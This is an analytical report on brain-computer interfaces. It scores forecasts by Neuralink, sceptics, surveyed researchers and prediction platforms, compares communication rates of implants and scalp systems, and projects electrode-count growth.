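Neuralink's most ambitious numbers come from investor documents that Bloomberg reported on in July 2025. By 2029, the company expected to have approval for Telepathy, its implant for controlling computers, and to reach 2,000 surgeries and $100 million in revenue a year. By 2031, it aimed for 20,000 surgeries a year, at least $1 billion in annual revenue and five large clinics, according to Reuters' *Neuralink targets $1 billion revenue by 2031, Bloomberg News reports* (2025). 陳, writing for the Taiwanese financial site Anue, adds that the targets for 2030 were to have Blindsight on the market, perform 10,000 surgeries and bring in more than $500 million in revenue.

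Health Tech World's *Neuralink targets 20,000 brain chip patients by 2031* and Quartz give matching figures for 2029 and 2031. All of these outlets relied on the same documents, so their agreement confirms what Neuralink told investors but not that the plan is realistic. Neuralink also used the documents to seek investment, so the figures are company targets rather than sincere forecasts.

The revenue targets all work out to about $50,000 per surgery, which is within the estimated cost of a NEO implant in China, so the price is plausible. The number of operations would be harder to reach. Going from one or two a month to 2,000 a year would require an increase of more than a hundredfold in three years, followed by a tenfold increase in the next two. Lasik also grew a hundredfold, from 20,000 procedures a year to 2 million, but that took about 20 years, according to Wait But Why. Growth is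 easier from a very small base, but Neuralink's surgery, unlike Lasik, requires opening the skull.

If five clinics split 20,000 surgeries a year equally, each would do 4,000, or 16 every working day. Only the automated procedure that Musk forecast for 2026 could make that practical, so the 2031 targets depend on a forecast whose deadline is near.

Approval by the end of 2029 would come just over three years after permission for the LINK trial. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reports that the trial will follow participants for 24 months. If the FDA wants 24 months of data from every participant, that leaves 13 months for recruitment, surgery, analysis and review. NeuroPace needed about four years for the analysis, application and review alone. The FDA could accept results from earlier in the trial, which would make approval by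 the end of 2029 possible, though still very fast. Even then, approval would probably cover only people with ALS, a rare disease, and 2,000 operations a year would be a lot for that group.

Blindsight's schedule is just as tight. If its first human implant comes in early 2027, Neuralink will have less than four years to finish its trials and get approval by the end of 2030. The Argus II took six years to get from the start of its main trial to approval.

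Musk's earlier ratios give a rough idea of how far the 2029 date could slip. The documents allowed about 53 months from Bloomberg's report. Twice that would put Telepathy's approval in 2034, and three times that would put it in 2038. The 14-year median for older implants, counted from Arbaugh's operation, also gives 2038. But the ratios come from a single event and the median from four devices, and NEO reached the Chinese market in less than two and a half years. Neuralink also has far more money than Cyberkinetics had and has already satisfied the FDA twice, so an approval in the early 2030s would not be surprising.

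## What sceptics, surveyed researchers and prediction platforms expected

Kurzweil, Musk, DARPA and the start-ups were all promoting something, so their missed dates are weak evidence of how well other people forecast this field. Scientists and journalists who doubted Musk's plans also made forecasts. Researchers have given dates in surveys, and members of the public have given them on prediction platforms, which combine many people's forecasts of the same event.

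### The sceptics of 2017

In The Verge's *Elon Musk's dreams of merging AI and brains*, published in April 2017, the University of Chicago neuroscientist Sliman Bensmaia called Musk's four-year target for a brain-injury product "basically impossible". He thought ten years would be very ambitious and decades reasonable. The journalist Antonio Regalado rejected Musk's forecast that healthy people could be getting implants within eight to ten years, writing in MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don't Believe It*: "I say it's not going to happen." He also thought Facebook's two-year schedule for brain-controlled typing without surgery was probably unrealistic.

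Lee Miller, who works on interfaces for spinal cord injury at Northwestern University, told The Verge that Neuralink had a chance of recording 10,000 neurons, but not many more, within four to eight years. He also doubted implants would become a gaming interface this century. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist at the University of Toronto, thought it almost impossible to collect enough data to train software on language. Popular Science's *Brain interfaces aren’t nearly as easy as Elon Musk makes them seem*, from around the time of Neuralink's 2019 presentation, quoted an expert named Wu, who called Musk's timeline "a little aggressive" and expected no human tests for about three years.

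| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Result in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensmaia | No Neuralink product for brain injuries within four years | April 2021 | Correct |
| Regalado | Facebook probably won't reach 100 words per minute without surgery in two years | April 2019 | Correct |
| Regalado | Healthy people won't be getting implants within ten years | April 2027 | Open, almost certainly correct |
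| Miller | Neuralink won't record many more than 10,000 neurons within eight years | April 2025 | Correct |
| Miller | No gaming interface this century | 2100 | Open |
| Wu | Human tests begin in about three years | About July 2022 | Late, delay ratio about 1.5 |
| Richards | Collecting enough data to decode language is almost impossible | None | Wrong for attempted speech |

Bensmaia's forecast of "decades" is harder to judge than his denial. Neuralink still has no product for brain injuries, so on a strict reading he may still be right. But NEO, which helps people with spinal injuries to grasp, won approval 8.9 years after he spoke. If any approved interface that restores movement counts, Musk's forecast of four years was closer than "decades".

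Regalado argued from the precedent of NeuroPace, which started in 1997 and got its seizure implant approved 16 years later, in 2013, for a serious illness in which brain surgery is common. At that pace, Neuralink would get its first approval in 2032, and Regalado expected regulators to demand far more evidence of safety for healthy people. He knew of only one healthy person with a brain implant, a scientist who had the operation in Central America as an experiment on himself and suffered life-threatening complications. Another self-experiment like this would not fulfill Musk's forecast, which was about implants as a new kind of computer interface.

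Even some sceptics were too optimistic. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, far too few for the 10,000 neurons that Miller thought possible. Wu expected human tests about 18 months earlier than they happened.

Miller's doubts about gaming with implants concerned people without disabilities, for whom he thought the risks made little sense. They don't apply to patients such as Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first, who has already played chess with his implant.

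### Where the doubters were wrong, and Bostrom's objection

Richards made the clearest mistake. He argued that people can have infinitely many thoughts, so software would need enormous amounts of data to learn them. He added that even if volunteers spent two years thinking different thoughts to train the software, the next user's brain might encode them differently, and the work would have to start again.

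The speech decoder for the man with ALS avoided this problem by identifying the sounds of English instead of thoughts, then using language models to turn those sounds into words. Richards was right that the software has to be trained on each person's brain activity, but the training takes hours, not years. His argument still applies to thoughts in general, which nobody can decode.

Regalado had noticed part of the solution when he pointed out that typing systems worked better if the computer completed the user's words, so even partial brain signals could produce complete output.

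The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that healthy people would gain much from implants, and better decoding does not answer his objections. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that implants were unlikely to be widely used for enhancement any time soon, which made them an unpromising route to intelligence far above the human level. Surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from a computer outside the body. The eyes already send the brain roughly ten million bits per second. The bottleneck is how slowly the brain makes sense of information, which a faster connection would not change. A computer also could not simply copy knowledge into someone's head, because brains have no common format for storing it.

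Bostrom gave no date, so his forecast can't be scored. Twelve years after he made it, healthy people still cannot buy such an implant. Speech implants are compatible with his view because they help people who have lost their ordinary way of communicating. An implant that made healthy people better at some task than the same software on a screen would be evidence against it.

Other sceptics also separated medical uses from enhancement. Kahn, Vanian and Khan (2022) judged in *Elon Musk claims Neuralink’s brain implants will ‘save’ memories like photos* that restoring movement after a spinal injury was "well within reach", and NEO supports this judgement. They put a high-bandwidth link between brain and computer "years, if not decades, away", which is too vague to test.

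### What researchers expected

*The Asilomar Survey* (Nijboer, Clausen and colleagues, 2011) reports answers from 145 researchers, about half of those at a 2010 BCI conference in California. The respondents estimated when four kinds of BCI would reach the market, choosing from "already exists", within 5 years, 6 to 10 years, more than 10 years and never.

| Kind of BCI | Said it was already on sale | Median answer | Outcome |
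|---|---|---|---|
| For healthy users | 27.6% | Within 5 years | Already on sale in 2010 |
| Assistive technology, such as a spelling program | 16.6% | Within 5 years | Already on sale in 2010 |
| Therapy, such as brain training after a stroke | 9.9% | 6 to 10 years | Already on sale in 2010, but of disputed value |
| Prostheses, such as a robotic arm | 0.7% | 6 to 10 years | Late or overdue, delay ratio about 1.6 |

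Nearly three-quarters of these specialists did not know that companies were already selling BCIs to healthy people. By then NeuroSky had sold about a million EEG headsets, according to *A Preliminary Survey on the Perception of Marketability of Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCI)* (Nijboer, Allison and colleagues, 2012). The Austrian firm g.tec had sold only 30 to 40 of its Intendix spelling systems for disabled people. One respondent accepted that the headsets were BCIs but called them "crude and not what we all dreamed of".

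Only the forecast for prostheses is a useful test, because the other products already existed. The median forecast was ten years, and NEO was approved nearly 16 years after the survey. NEO uses a glove to move the user's own hand. If only a robotic limb counts, the forecast is overdue, and the wait so far is also about 1.6 times as long as forecast.

The question was also vague, because Nijboer and colleagues did not specify whether the device needed surgery or how well it had to work. They warned that people with the time, money and enthusiasm to attend a major conference might be unusually optimistic. About a third of respondents were PhD students, and nearly two-thirds had entered the field since 2006.

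A larger European survey, part of the European Commission-funded BNCI Horizon 2020 project to write a roadmap for the field, has similar problems. Van Steensel, Real and colleagues (2015, *Contribution to roadmap*) invited 3,291 researchers to suggest BCI applications that could be feasible in the next five to ten years, and 298 replied. Because the question fixed the period in advance, the survey provides no median predicted date.

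The replies closely matched the researchers' own work. Some 89% of respondents worked mainly with non-invasive systems, and 86% of the 318 usable suggestions were non-invasive. Only 22 suggestions (7%) were for implants that replace a lost function such as speech. Such implants have since produced some of the field's best results. The ten years are over, but the suggestions cannot be scored one by one because "feasible" has no agreed test. *The brain-computer interface researcher's questionnaire* (Vansteensel, Kristo and colleagues, 2017), the published version, called researchers "quite optimistic" while noting that hardly anyone used BCIs in daily life.

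Horizon 2020 Projects' *Graz University creates brain-computer interfaces strategy* reports that the finished roadmap envisioned a broad range of brain-controlled applications being standard in medical treatment, therapy and personal health monitoring by 2025. That had not happened by then, so the forecast is overdue, with a delay ratio of at least 1.1.

More than 60 experts met in Austria in 2014 to discuss the roadmap. Brunner, Birbaumer and colleagues (2015), in *BNCI Horizon 2020*, concluded that communication and control would "play only a minor part in the future". They expected enhancement to have the largest market, with products such as systems that detect lapses in a driver's attention. Headsets for healthy people do outnumber implants by thousands to one, but Neuralink, Synchron and Paradromics are all testing implants for communication and control. The experts were more accurate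 in expecting patients to use implants to compensate for movement disorders, as NEO's users now do.

*Roadmap* (Bauernfeind, Brunner and colleagues, 2015) was intended to support the Commission's funding decisions, and many of the people consulted for it stood to benefit from that funding.

Other expert opinions are too vague to score. Velloso (2016), in *Understanding present and future of ELSA in Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, found that 67 of 84 knowledgeable respondents saw BCIs as part of "a new era of human enhancement", but the question set no date. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) predicts that neural interfaces will be among the most transformative uses of AI within a decade, but "transformative" has no clear test.

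### Prediction platforms

Prediction platforms usually ask more precise questions and keep a record of the answers. *When will Neuralink first implant a brain-machine interface device* (Jgalt, 2022), a question on Metaculus, one of the largest platforms, asked for the date of the company's first human operation. The 110 forecasters' combined estimate was 22 August 2024, almost seven months later than the actual date. When the question opened in January 2022, Musk was forecasting human trials by the end of that year, which was 13 months too early.

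The comparison favours the crowd, but the page gives no date for its estimate of August 2024. The forecasters did very well if they made that estimate at the start, with a delay ratio of about 0.8, but much worse if they still expected August a few days before the operation, when Neuralink had been recruiting for months.

The other resolved question is Metaculus' *Will Bill Gates fund a brain-computer interface company before 2031?* (2021). The answer was yes, and the 72 forecasters had given it a 20% chance. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score here is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, which is poor, since a perfect forecast scores 0 and always answering 50% scores 0.25. However, it reflects a misjudgement about one investor, and the date of the 20% forecast is unknown.

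A third question, Metaculus' *Will any coding tool introduce an integration with brain-computer interface technology*, has a dated forecast but no recorded result. In June 2026, forecasters gave a 2% chance that this would happen before November. If it did not happen, their Brier score is 0.0004, but such an unlikely event is easy to forecast.

The open questions are closer to what Musk and Kurzweil have promised. Metaculus' *When will the US FDA grant Neuralink permission to sell* (2020) is about sales to general consumers, and its *When will Elon Musk have any device, such as a brain-machine interface* (2019) is about an implant in Musk's own brain. The research institute RAND's Forecasting Initiative ran a related question, *Will the FDA grant market approval for a brain-computer interface (BCI)* (2025). Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, lists several more alongside *What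 Percent of The BCI Market Will Neuralink have in 2040?*

| Open question | Platform | Latest estimate found |
|---|---|---|
| FDA lets Neuralink sell an implant to general consumers | Metaculus | August 2033 (June 2026) |
| Elon Musk gets a brain implant | Metaculus | August 2036 (November 2025) |
| People can communicate by telepathy before 2050 | Metaculus | 43% (June 2026) |
| FDA approves an implanted BCI for able-bodied people by the end of 2030 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 6% (February 2025) |
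| Neuralink releases a mass-market implant by 2030 | Manifold | 25% (December 2025) |
| More than 200 people have a Neuralink implant by August 2027 | Manifold | 51% (December 2025) |
| At least 100,000 people in the US have implanted BCIs by 2040 | Manifold | 52% (December 2025) |

Some of these estimates are hard to reconcile. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that Neuralink would be allowed to sell to general consumers by June 2029. Two months later, RAND's forecasters gave a 6% chance that regulators would approve any company's implant for able-bodied people by the end of 2030. RAND's question covers more companies and allows 18 more months, so its probability should be higher. Perhaps some Metaculus forecasters count patients as general consumers. RAND's lower figure is easier to defend, because its question requires approval that explicitly covers able-bodied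 people, and Neuralink's pivotal trial includes none.

Manifold's 51% estimate now looks much too high, because Neuralink would have to go from just over 30 recipients to more than 200 in nine months. That would require nearly 20 operations a month, up from one or two. There may be enough demand, since Current Affairs' *Don't Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* reported a waiting list of 10,000 people.

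The number of forecasters is also small. Only 37 people had taken part in the telepathy question by June 2026, when the estimate was 43%, down from 60% in November 2025. The platforms have no meaningful track record on BCIs, because only two questions have resolved and neither has a dated forecast.

### Independent forecasters against promoters

Independent forecasters predicted the timing of products and trials more accurately than developers did. For Neuralink's first human implant, Musk's forecasts had delay ratios of 2.0 to 3.7, while Wu's had a ratio of about 1.5. The Asilomar researchers' forecast for prostheses had a ratio of about 1.6, while Cyberkinetics' forecast for BrainGate has already reached at least 4.4. The independent forecasts were also usually too early, but by less. This comparison covers only a handful of forecasts, and the devices differ.

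The sceptics' correct predictions that something would not happen are weaker evidence of skill. Eight of the nine Musk forecasts that have come due were wrong, so someone who knew nothing about brains could have scored 89% by answering "no" every time. Their only wrong answer would have been on whether the FDA would permit Neuralink's human trial.

Independent forecasters had no clear advantage in predicting what the technology could do. Richards underestimated speech decoding, and few researchers in the European survey suggested the kind of implant that made it work. Regalado and Bostrom made better-supported forecasts about healthy users because they considered the risks of surgery and the alternatives to it, and better decoding has not changed either of these.

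## Communication speed achieved by people with implants

Some paralysed people with implants can now move a cursor about as fast as most people move a mouse. Casey Harrell, the man with ALS whose implant decodes attempted speech, communicates at 56 words per minute, compared with 90 to 170 for ordinary speech. Researchers report such results in bits, characters or words, and the same device can look fast or slow depending on the unit.

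### Two formulas for bits per second

The usual formula for information transfer rate comes from Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues, who published it in 1998. Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, derive it from two assumptions. The user is equally likely to want any of the options, and a decoder that makes a mistake is equally likely to pick any of the wrong ones. The rate in bits per second is then:

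[log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P) ÷ (N − 1))] ÷ T

N is the number of options, P is the probability that the decoder picks the intended one, and T is the time per selection in seconds. The first term, log₂ N, is the number of bits in a perfect selection, or 3 bits for eight keys. The other two terms subtract the information lost to mistakes.

In *High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Ming, Pei and colleagues, 2025), one participant chose among 80 targets with 95.25% accuracy, taking 0.7 seconds per selection. Each selection carried 6.322 − 0.067 − 0.508 = 5.747 bits, which works out to 8.2 bits per second.

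Tests of cursor control use a different formula. One square in a grid lights up, the user moves the cursor there and selects it, and another square lights up. The rate is:

log₂(N − 1) × (C − E) ÷ t

Here N is the number of squares, C the number of correct selections, E the number of wrong ones and t the length of the test in seconds. If E is larger than C, the rate is zero. Subtracting E accounts for the extra selection a typist needs to delete a wrong letter, and subtracting 1 from N reserves one option for the delete key. Suppose a user makes 90 correct selections and 4 wrong ones in two minutes on a grid of 36 squares. Since log₂ 35 is 5.13, the rate is 5.13 × 86 ÷ 120, or 3.7 bits per second.

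Wolpaw's formula also gives 3.7 for that user, but the two results diverge as accuracy falls. If half the selections on the same grid are wrong, the grid formula gives zero, because the user needs every correct selection to undo a mistake. Wolpaw's formula still gives 1.6 bits per selection. Bekhelifi and Mebtouche (2026) criticise Wolpaw's formula in *Which Metric Reflects the Spelling Rate Accuracy* for ignoring what happens when a speller produces a wrong character.

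### Why words, characters and bits are hard to compare

Speech researchers count actual words, while typing researchers count every five characters as a word, so 110 characters per minute equals 22 words per minute. Converting either rate into bits is harder, because the result depends on how predictable the message is. In a grid test, the computer picks the target squares at random, so each correct selection carries the maximum information. English is far more predictable, so a typed letter carries less.

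Even for one person using one device, the bit rate measured on the grid can be much higher than the rate at which typing conveys information. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues, 2017) reports results for a 63-year-old man with a spinal cord injury who averaged 3.7 bits per second on the grid. With the same cursor, he copied sentences at 39.2 characters per minute, or 7.8 words per minute. Jayalath and colleagues estimate that a word of spoken English carries 9.77 bits on average, based on how often each word appears in British film and television subtitles. By that estimate, his typing conveyed only about 1.3 bits per second, roughly a third of his score on the grid.

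The same conversion for Harrell's 56 words per minute gives 56 × 9.77 ÷ 60, or 9.1 bits per second, if every word is right. Jayalath and colleagues use the 2.5% word error rate from his 2024 tests to estimate 9.16 bits per word, which lowers the rate to 8.5 bits per second. Even that is probably too high, because the estimate treats each word as independent of the others, whereas words in a real sentence are partly predictable from the ones before.

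### Cursor control

| Date | User | Electrodes implanted | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Woman with ALS | 96 | 0.93 |
| 2017 | The same woman | 96 | 2.2 |
| 2017 | Man with a spinal cord injury | 192 | 3.7, or 4.2 on a denser grid |
| Early 2024 | Noland Arbaugh, first session | 1,024 | 4.6 |
| May 2024 | Arbaugh | 1,024 | 8.0 |
| After May 2024 | Arbaugh | 1,024 | 9.5 |
| January 2026 | Another Neuralink participant | 1,024 | More than 10 |

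A third participant in the 2017 study, who also had ALS, averaged 1.4 bits per second, so results vary a lot between people. He selected squares by hovering over them, because he died before the team could give him a way to click. The woman could still move her fingers, which might have raised her score, but she scored the same when she tried to keep them still.

The later figures come from Neuralink and the outlets that follow it. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) gives Arbaugh's first two scores, ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* gives the 9.5, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that a participant named Nick passed 10 within his first week. These are best scores, while the 2017 figures are averages over many two-minute tests. The man with the spinal cord injury reached 4.36 in one of his tests, which is a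 fairer comparison with Arbaugh's 9.5.

The grids also differ in size. ElonX describes Neuralink's as 30 squares by 30, so each correct selection counts for 9.8 bits, compared with 5.1 on a six-by-six grid. At 9.5 bits per second, Arbaugh was making almost one correct selection per second, while the man in the 2017 study averaged one every 1.4 seconds. Arbaugh was about a third faster at selecting squares, and most of the rise in bits per second came from the smaller squares. Smaller squares take more precise control to hit, so the improvement is real, but it would help less on a keyboard with a few dozen large keys.

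Arbaugh's score fell to about 2 bits per second when most of the threads came out of his brain, and it recovered after Neuralink changed its software. He set the record of 9.5 with about 15% of his electrodes working. That is roughly 150, fewer than the 192 implanted in the man from the 2017 study, so having more electrodes doesn't explain his record. On his first day, Neuralink's second participant beat the best score from any other company's or university's device, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* on his case. He did so with 39% of his electrodes working, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

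### Handwriting and finger typing

In 2021, a Stanford team led by Francis Willett more than doubled the typing speed of the man with the spinal cord injury without changing his implant. He tried to write letters by hand instead of steering a cursor, and the decoder recognised each letter from his brain activity. He reached 90 characters per minute, with about 6% of characters wrong before autocorrection. The brain activity for different letters is easier to tell apart than the activity for straight movements towards neighbouring keys, because each letter takes a different series of pen strokes.

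The next advance was typing by trying to move individual fingers as if on a standard keyboard. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) describes two people who did this, and reports that the decoder needed as few as 30 sentences for calibration. The faster participant, who had a spinal cord injury, reached 110 characters, or 22 words, per minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. The other, who had ALS and could not speak, typed more slowly. Both used the system where they lived, but it needed recalibrating before each use, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

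Typing speed with implants in the hand area of the brain has risen only 22% since 2021, after more than doubling in the previous four years. The studies had so few participants that some of the difference in their results may be due to differences between the people tested.

### Speech

Speech implants are faster because a single attempt at a word replaces several keystrokes. Each row of the table describes one participant.

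| Year | Implant | Words per minute | Vocabulary | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Surface, 128 electrodes | 15 | 50 | 25.6% |
| 2023 | Surface, 253 electrodes | 78 | 1,024 | 25.5% |
| 2023 | Intracortical, 256 electrodes | 62 | 125,000 | 23.8% |
| 2024 | Intracortical, 256 electrodes (Harrell) | 32 | 125,000 | 2.5% |
| 2026 | The same implant | 56 | 125,000 | Under 1% |

The earlier participants were trying to say sentences that researchers had given them, while Harrell's speeds come from his own conversations, in which he also had to think of what to say. The apparent fall in speed in 2024 is therefore misleading. Harrell's error rates, however, come from prompted sentences. His speed later rose from 32 to 56 words per minute with the same electrodes. Sergey Stavisky, a senior author of the home-use study, told UC Davis Health (2026) that the newer system keeps up as Harrell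 tries to speak faster.

Since 2023, the main improvements have been in accuracy and independence. Harrell's first system worked only when someone from the research team was there to set it up. With the later one, he produced 183,060 sentences and almost 2 million words over nearly two years, according to Nature Asia's *Neuroscience* (2026). At his average speed, that much speech would take just under 600 of the 3,800 hours he used the system. Harrell writes in Springer Nature Communities' *Living life through a brain-computer interface* that speech was "only half of the puzzle", because he also needed a computer mouse to work independently.

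He rated 92% of his sentences at least mostly correct. That is good enough for many conversations, but he might still have to repeat or correct about one sentence in twelve, and the rate of 56 words per minute is not adjusted for this.

### How much of the language a decoder can convey

Word error rates can also mislead when vocabularies differ. A decoder limited to 50 words can score perfectly in a test that uses only those words, but its user cannot say anything else. Jayalath and colleagues propose a measure called open-vocabulary mutual information to correct for this. It multiplies the probability that a word the user wants is in the decoder's vocabulary by the average information the decoder conveys about words in that vocabulary.

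They illustrate it with a user who is equally likely to want any of 1,000 words. One decoder covers 50 of the words and always identifies them correctly. It conveys 5.64 bits for each of those words, but they are only 5% of the words the user might want, so it scores 0.28 bits per intended word. Another decoder covers all 1,000 words and is right half the time. It scores 3.98 bits, about fourteen times as much.

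Jayalath and colleagues then applied the measure to real systems, using the subtitle frequencies as their estimate of what people want to say. They express each score as a share of the 9.77 bits in an average word:

| System | Vocabulary | Share of information conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, single words | 50 | 2.4% |
| 2021, sentences with a language model | 50 | 4.7% |
| 2023, sentences with a language model | 50 | 6.4% |
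| 2023, sentences with a language model | 125,000 | 72.0% |
| 2024, sentences with a language model | 125,000 | 93.7% |

The rise from 2.4% to 93.7% in three years slightly exaggerates the progress, because only the later figure includes help from a language model. The fairer comparison is 4.7% to 93.7%. About three-quarters of that gain came from enlarging the vocabulary in 2023, even though accuracy fell from 90.9% to 76.2% of words with the larger vocabulary. Most of the rest came in 2024, when accuracy rose to 97.5% with a vocabulary of the same size.

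The scores also depend on what the user wants to say. For a set of 36 core words meant for people who rely on communication aids, the 2021 system's share was 30.7% instead of 4.7%. It was therefore much more useful for basic requests than for open conversation. The measure gives no credit for paraphrase, so a user who says "doctor" because "neurologist" isn't in the decoder's vocabulary scores nothing for that word. It also counts bits per word rather than per second, so a slow system can score as well as a fast one.

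Because 93.7% is already conveyed, larger vocabularies and better accuracy can add little by this measure. Any large future gain in the rate of communication would have to come from speed.

### What language models add

Language models help most when several words fit the brain signals about equally well. In the 2021 speech study, the decoder identified 47.1% of single words correctly. When the participant attempted whole sentences and a language model helped decode them, 74.4% of words were correct. Context clearly improved decoding, but the tasks differed, so the language model may not account for the whole gain.

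The finger-typing system used a 5-gram model, a simpler language model that estimates how likely a word is from the four before it. Mass General Brigham's *brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes the model as the last step before the text appears. Pandarinath and colleagues left out word prediction in 2017 to measure the interface itself. Their typing speeds would have been higher with it, so part of the improvement since then comes from language models rather than better recordings.

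Language models help least with words that cannot be predicted from context, such as a password or an unfamiliar surname. They can also replace an unusual word with a common one that fits the sentence, and a listener would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

### Paradromics' 200 bits per second

The highest rate reported for a brain implant was measured in two sheep. Paradromics developed a test called SONIC to compare the hardware of different implants before human trials. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues put the company's Connexus implant in the part of each sheep's brain that processes sound (*Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*). They played rapid sequences of pure tones, and a neural network used recordings from 421 channels to identify which tone the sheep had just heard.

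The rates were 201.9 and 230.1 bits per second. The best results came with tones lasting about 10 milliseconds, or roughly 100 tones per second, so each tone yielded about two bits, enough to tell apart four equally likely tones. The whole process took 56 milliseconds. *SONIC*, the preprint on the test, reports more than 100 bits per second even with a delay of 11 milliseconds.

The researchers chose the tones and the sheep only heard them, so the sheep were not communicating. To send messages in the same way, a person would have to produce a new, deliberate and distinguishable pattern of brain activity 100 times a second, and nobody has shown that people can. The test measures how much information the implant can pick up when the brain receives a fast, precisely controlled stimulus. This is useful for designing hardware, because an implant that loses most of that information would also limit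 its user.

Paradromics' *Think Fast* nevertheless calls the result over 20 times faster than the first reported performance of systems such as Neuralink's. That compares a sheep's brain responses to sound with a person's deliberate control of a cursor. Perkins and colleagues also estimate about 10 bits per second for electrodes on the brain's surface and about 1 for those in a blood vessel. Both figures come from a competitor and are not based on running SONIC on those devices. A fair comparison would require other companies to run the same test, which Paradromics has invited them to do.

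### The best results from scalp electrodes

Scalp electrodes can match many implants in bits per second under special conditions. Ming and colleagues built a system in which 40 squares on a screen flicker at slightly different rates, from 8 to 15.8 times a second. When someone looks at a square, activity in the visual cortex follows its rhythm, and electrodes at the back of the head detect that activity. Each square also has up to five marks, and looking at a different mark changes the pattern across the electrodes, which raises the number of targets to as many as 200.

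Ten healthy people averaged 472.7 bits per minute, or 7.9 bits per second, compared with a record of 325 bits per minute from 2018. The grid formula would lower their average to about 7.7 bits per second. Ming and colleagues also give a "theoretical" rate of 61 bits per second, but it leaves out the time people need to move their eyes between targets, so nobody could communicate at that speed.

Even the 7.9 bits per second came from unusually favourable conditions. Participants kept their heads on a chin rest, and the screen highlighted each target for half a second before the flickering began, so they did not have to decide what to say or search for the right square. The system also depends on where the user is looking, and someone with such good eye control could use an eye tracker instead.

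Patients using scalp electrodes have communicated much more slowly than those with implants. Pandarinath and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which ten people with ALS achieved between 0.01 and 0.60 bits per second with a system that detects the brain's response when a chosen letter flashes. Non-invasive systems that decode words are also far behind implants. The best one that Jayalath and colleagues assessed conveyed 3.6% of the information in spoken English. It used a brain scanner, not scalp electrodes, and its participants were listening to speech instead of trying to produce it.

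### Compared with a mouse, a keyboard and a voice

| Task | Best result with an implant | People without paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor | More than 10 bits per second | 8 to 10 with a mouse |
| Typing | 22 words per minute | 12 to 19 on a phone, 40 to 60 by touch typing |
| Speaking | 56 words per minute at home | 90 to 170 |

The phone speeds come from studies published in 2008 and 2009, and Scientific American's report suggests that the average person now texts slightly faster than 22 words per minute. The mouse range comes from Tesla North. Neuralink's engineers scored about 10 bits per second with a mouse, and ElonX gives the record for a Neuralink employee as 17.1. The best implant users therefore match typical mouse users but not the fastest. They have also reached 10 bits per second, the rate that the researchers Zheng and Meister give for human behaviour in general, according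 to Paradromics.

Much lower speeds would be worthwhile for paralysed people. In a 2011 survey that Pandarinath and colleagues cite, 72% of people with ALS said they would be satisfied with a device that typed 15 to 19 characters per minute. The finger-typing system is more than five times as fast as that.

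## Forecasts from electrode counts, and the limit of human output

The best implant users already move a cursor about as fast as people with a mouse, so a much faster link would have to exceed what healthy hands can do. Forecasts of such a link usually start from the number of neurons an implant can record. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) describes a 2011 survey by the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording of 56 studies going back to the 1950s. They found that the largest number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. If the trend continued, they wrote, physiologists would be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within about 15 years, which meant by early 2026.

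### A thousand neurons in animals and in people

The forecast came true in animals. Electrode arrays could record about 250 neurons in 2013, according to Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues' *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*. At one doubling every 7.4 years, that number would be about 850 now. Musacchio reports that neuroscientists routinely record hundreds to thousands, using optical methods or Neuropixels, thin silicon probes with thousands of recording sites.

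Optical methods have recorded the most neurons. Researchers alter neurons so that they glow when active, then film them. By 2013 they could film about 100,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva, and they have since reached about a million in a mouse's cortex. But each image of the zebrafish took 1.25 seconds, more than a thousand times as long as a spike. Light also scatters in brain tissue, which limits how deep researchers can film.

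Electrode counts can make a device look better than it is. *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology* reports spikes on 34,187 electrodes at once, but the recording came from a piece of mouse retina outside the body, and several neighbouring electrodes picked up each neuron.

The numbers for people are much lower. *Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants* (Hahn, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 20 arrays of 96 electrodes each. On average, 35.6% of the electrodes picked up spikes, or about 34 per array. Neuralink's second participant had about 400 of 1,024 electrodes working. If the 2011 forecast is read as applying to people, it is therefore probably overdue, though by less than a year. From BrainGate's first array in 2004 to Neuralink's first implant in 2024, the number of electrodes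 per implant doubled about every six years. That is close to the trend in animals, but the estimate is based on only two devices.

### Ten doublings to a million

Going from a thousand neurons to a million takes about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At Stevenson and Kording's pace of one doubling every 7.4 years, that would take 74 years. Later analyses found faster growth. Stevenson shortened the estimated doubling time to 6 years, and xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) fitted a curve on which growth speeds up, with a doubling time of 3.6 years at that point. Stevenson then reran the analysis and got 4.5 to 5.6 years.

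| Estimate | Doubling time | Ten doublings | A million, starting from a thousand in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 7.4 years | 74 years | 2100 |
| Stevenson's first update | 6 years | 60 years | 2086 |
| Stevenson's reanalysis, 2021 | 4.5 to 5.6 years | 45 to 56 years | 2071 to 2082 |
| xcorr's accelerating curve, 2021 | 3.6 years | 36 years | 2062 |
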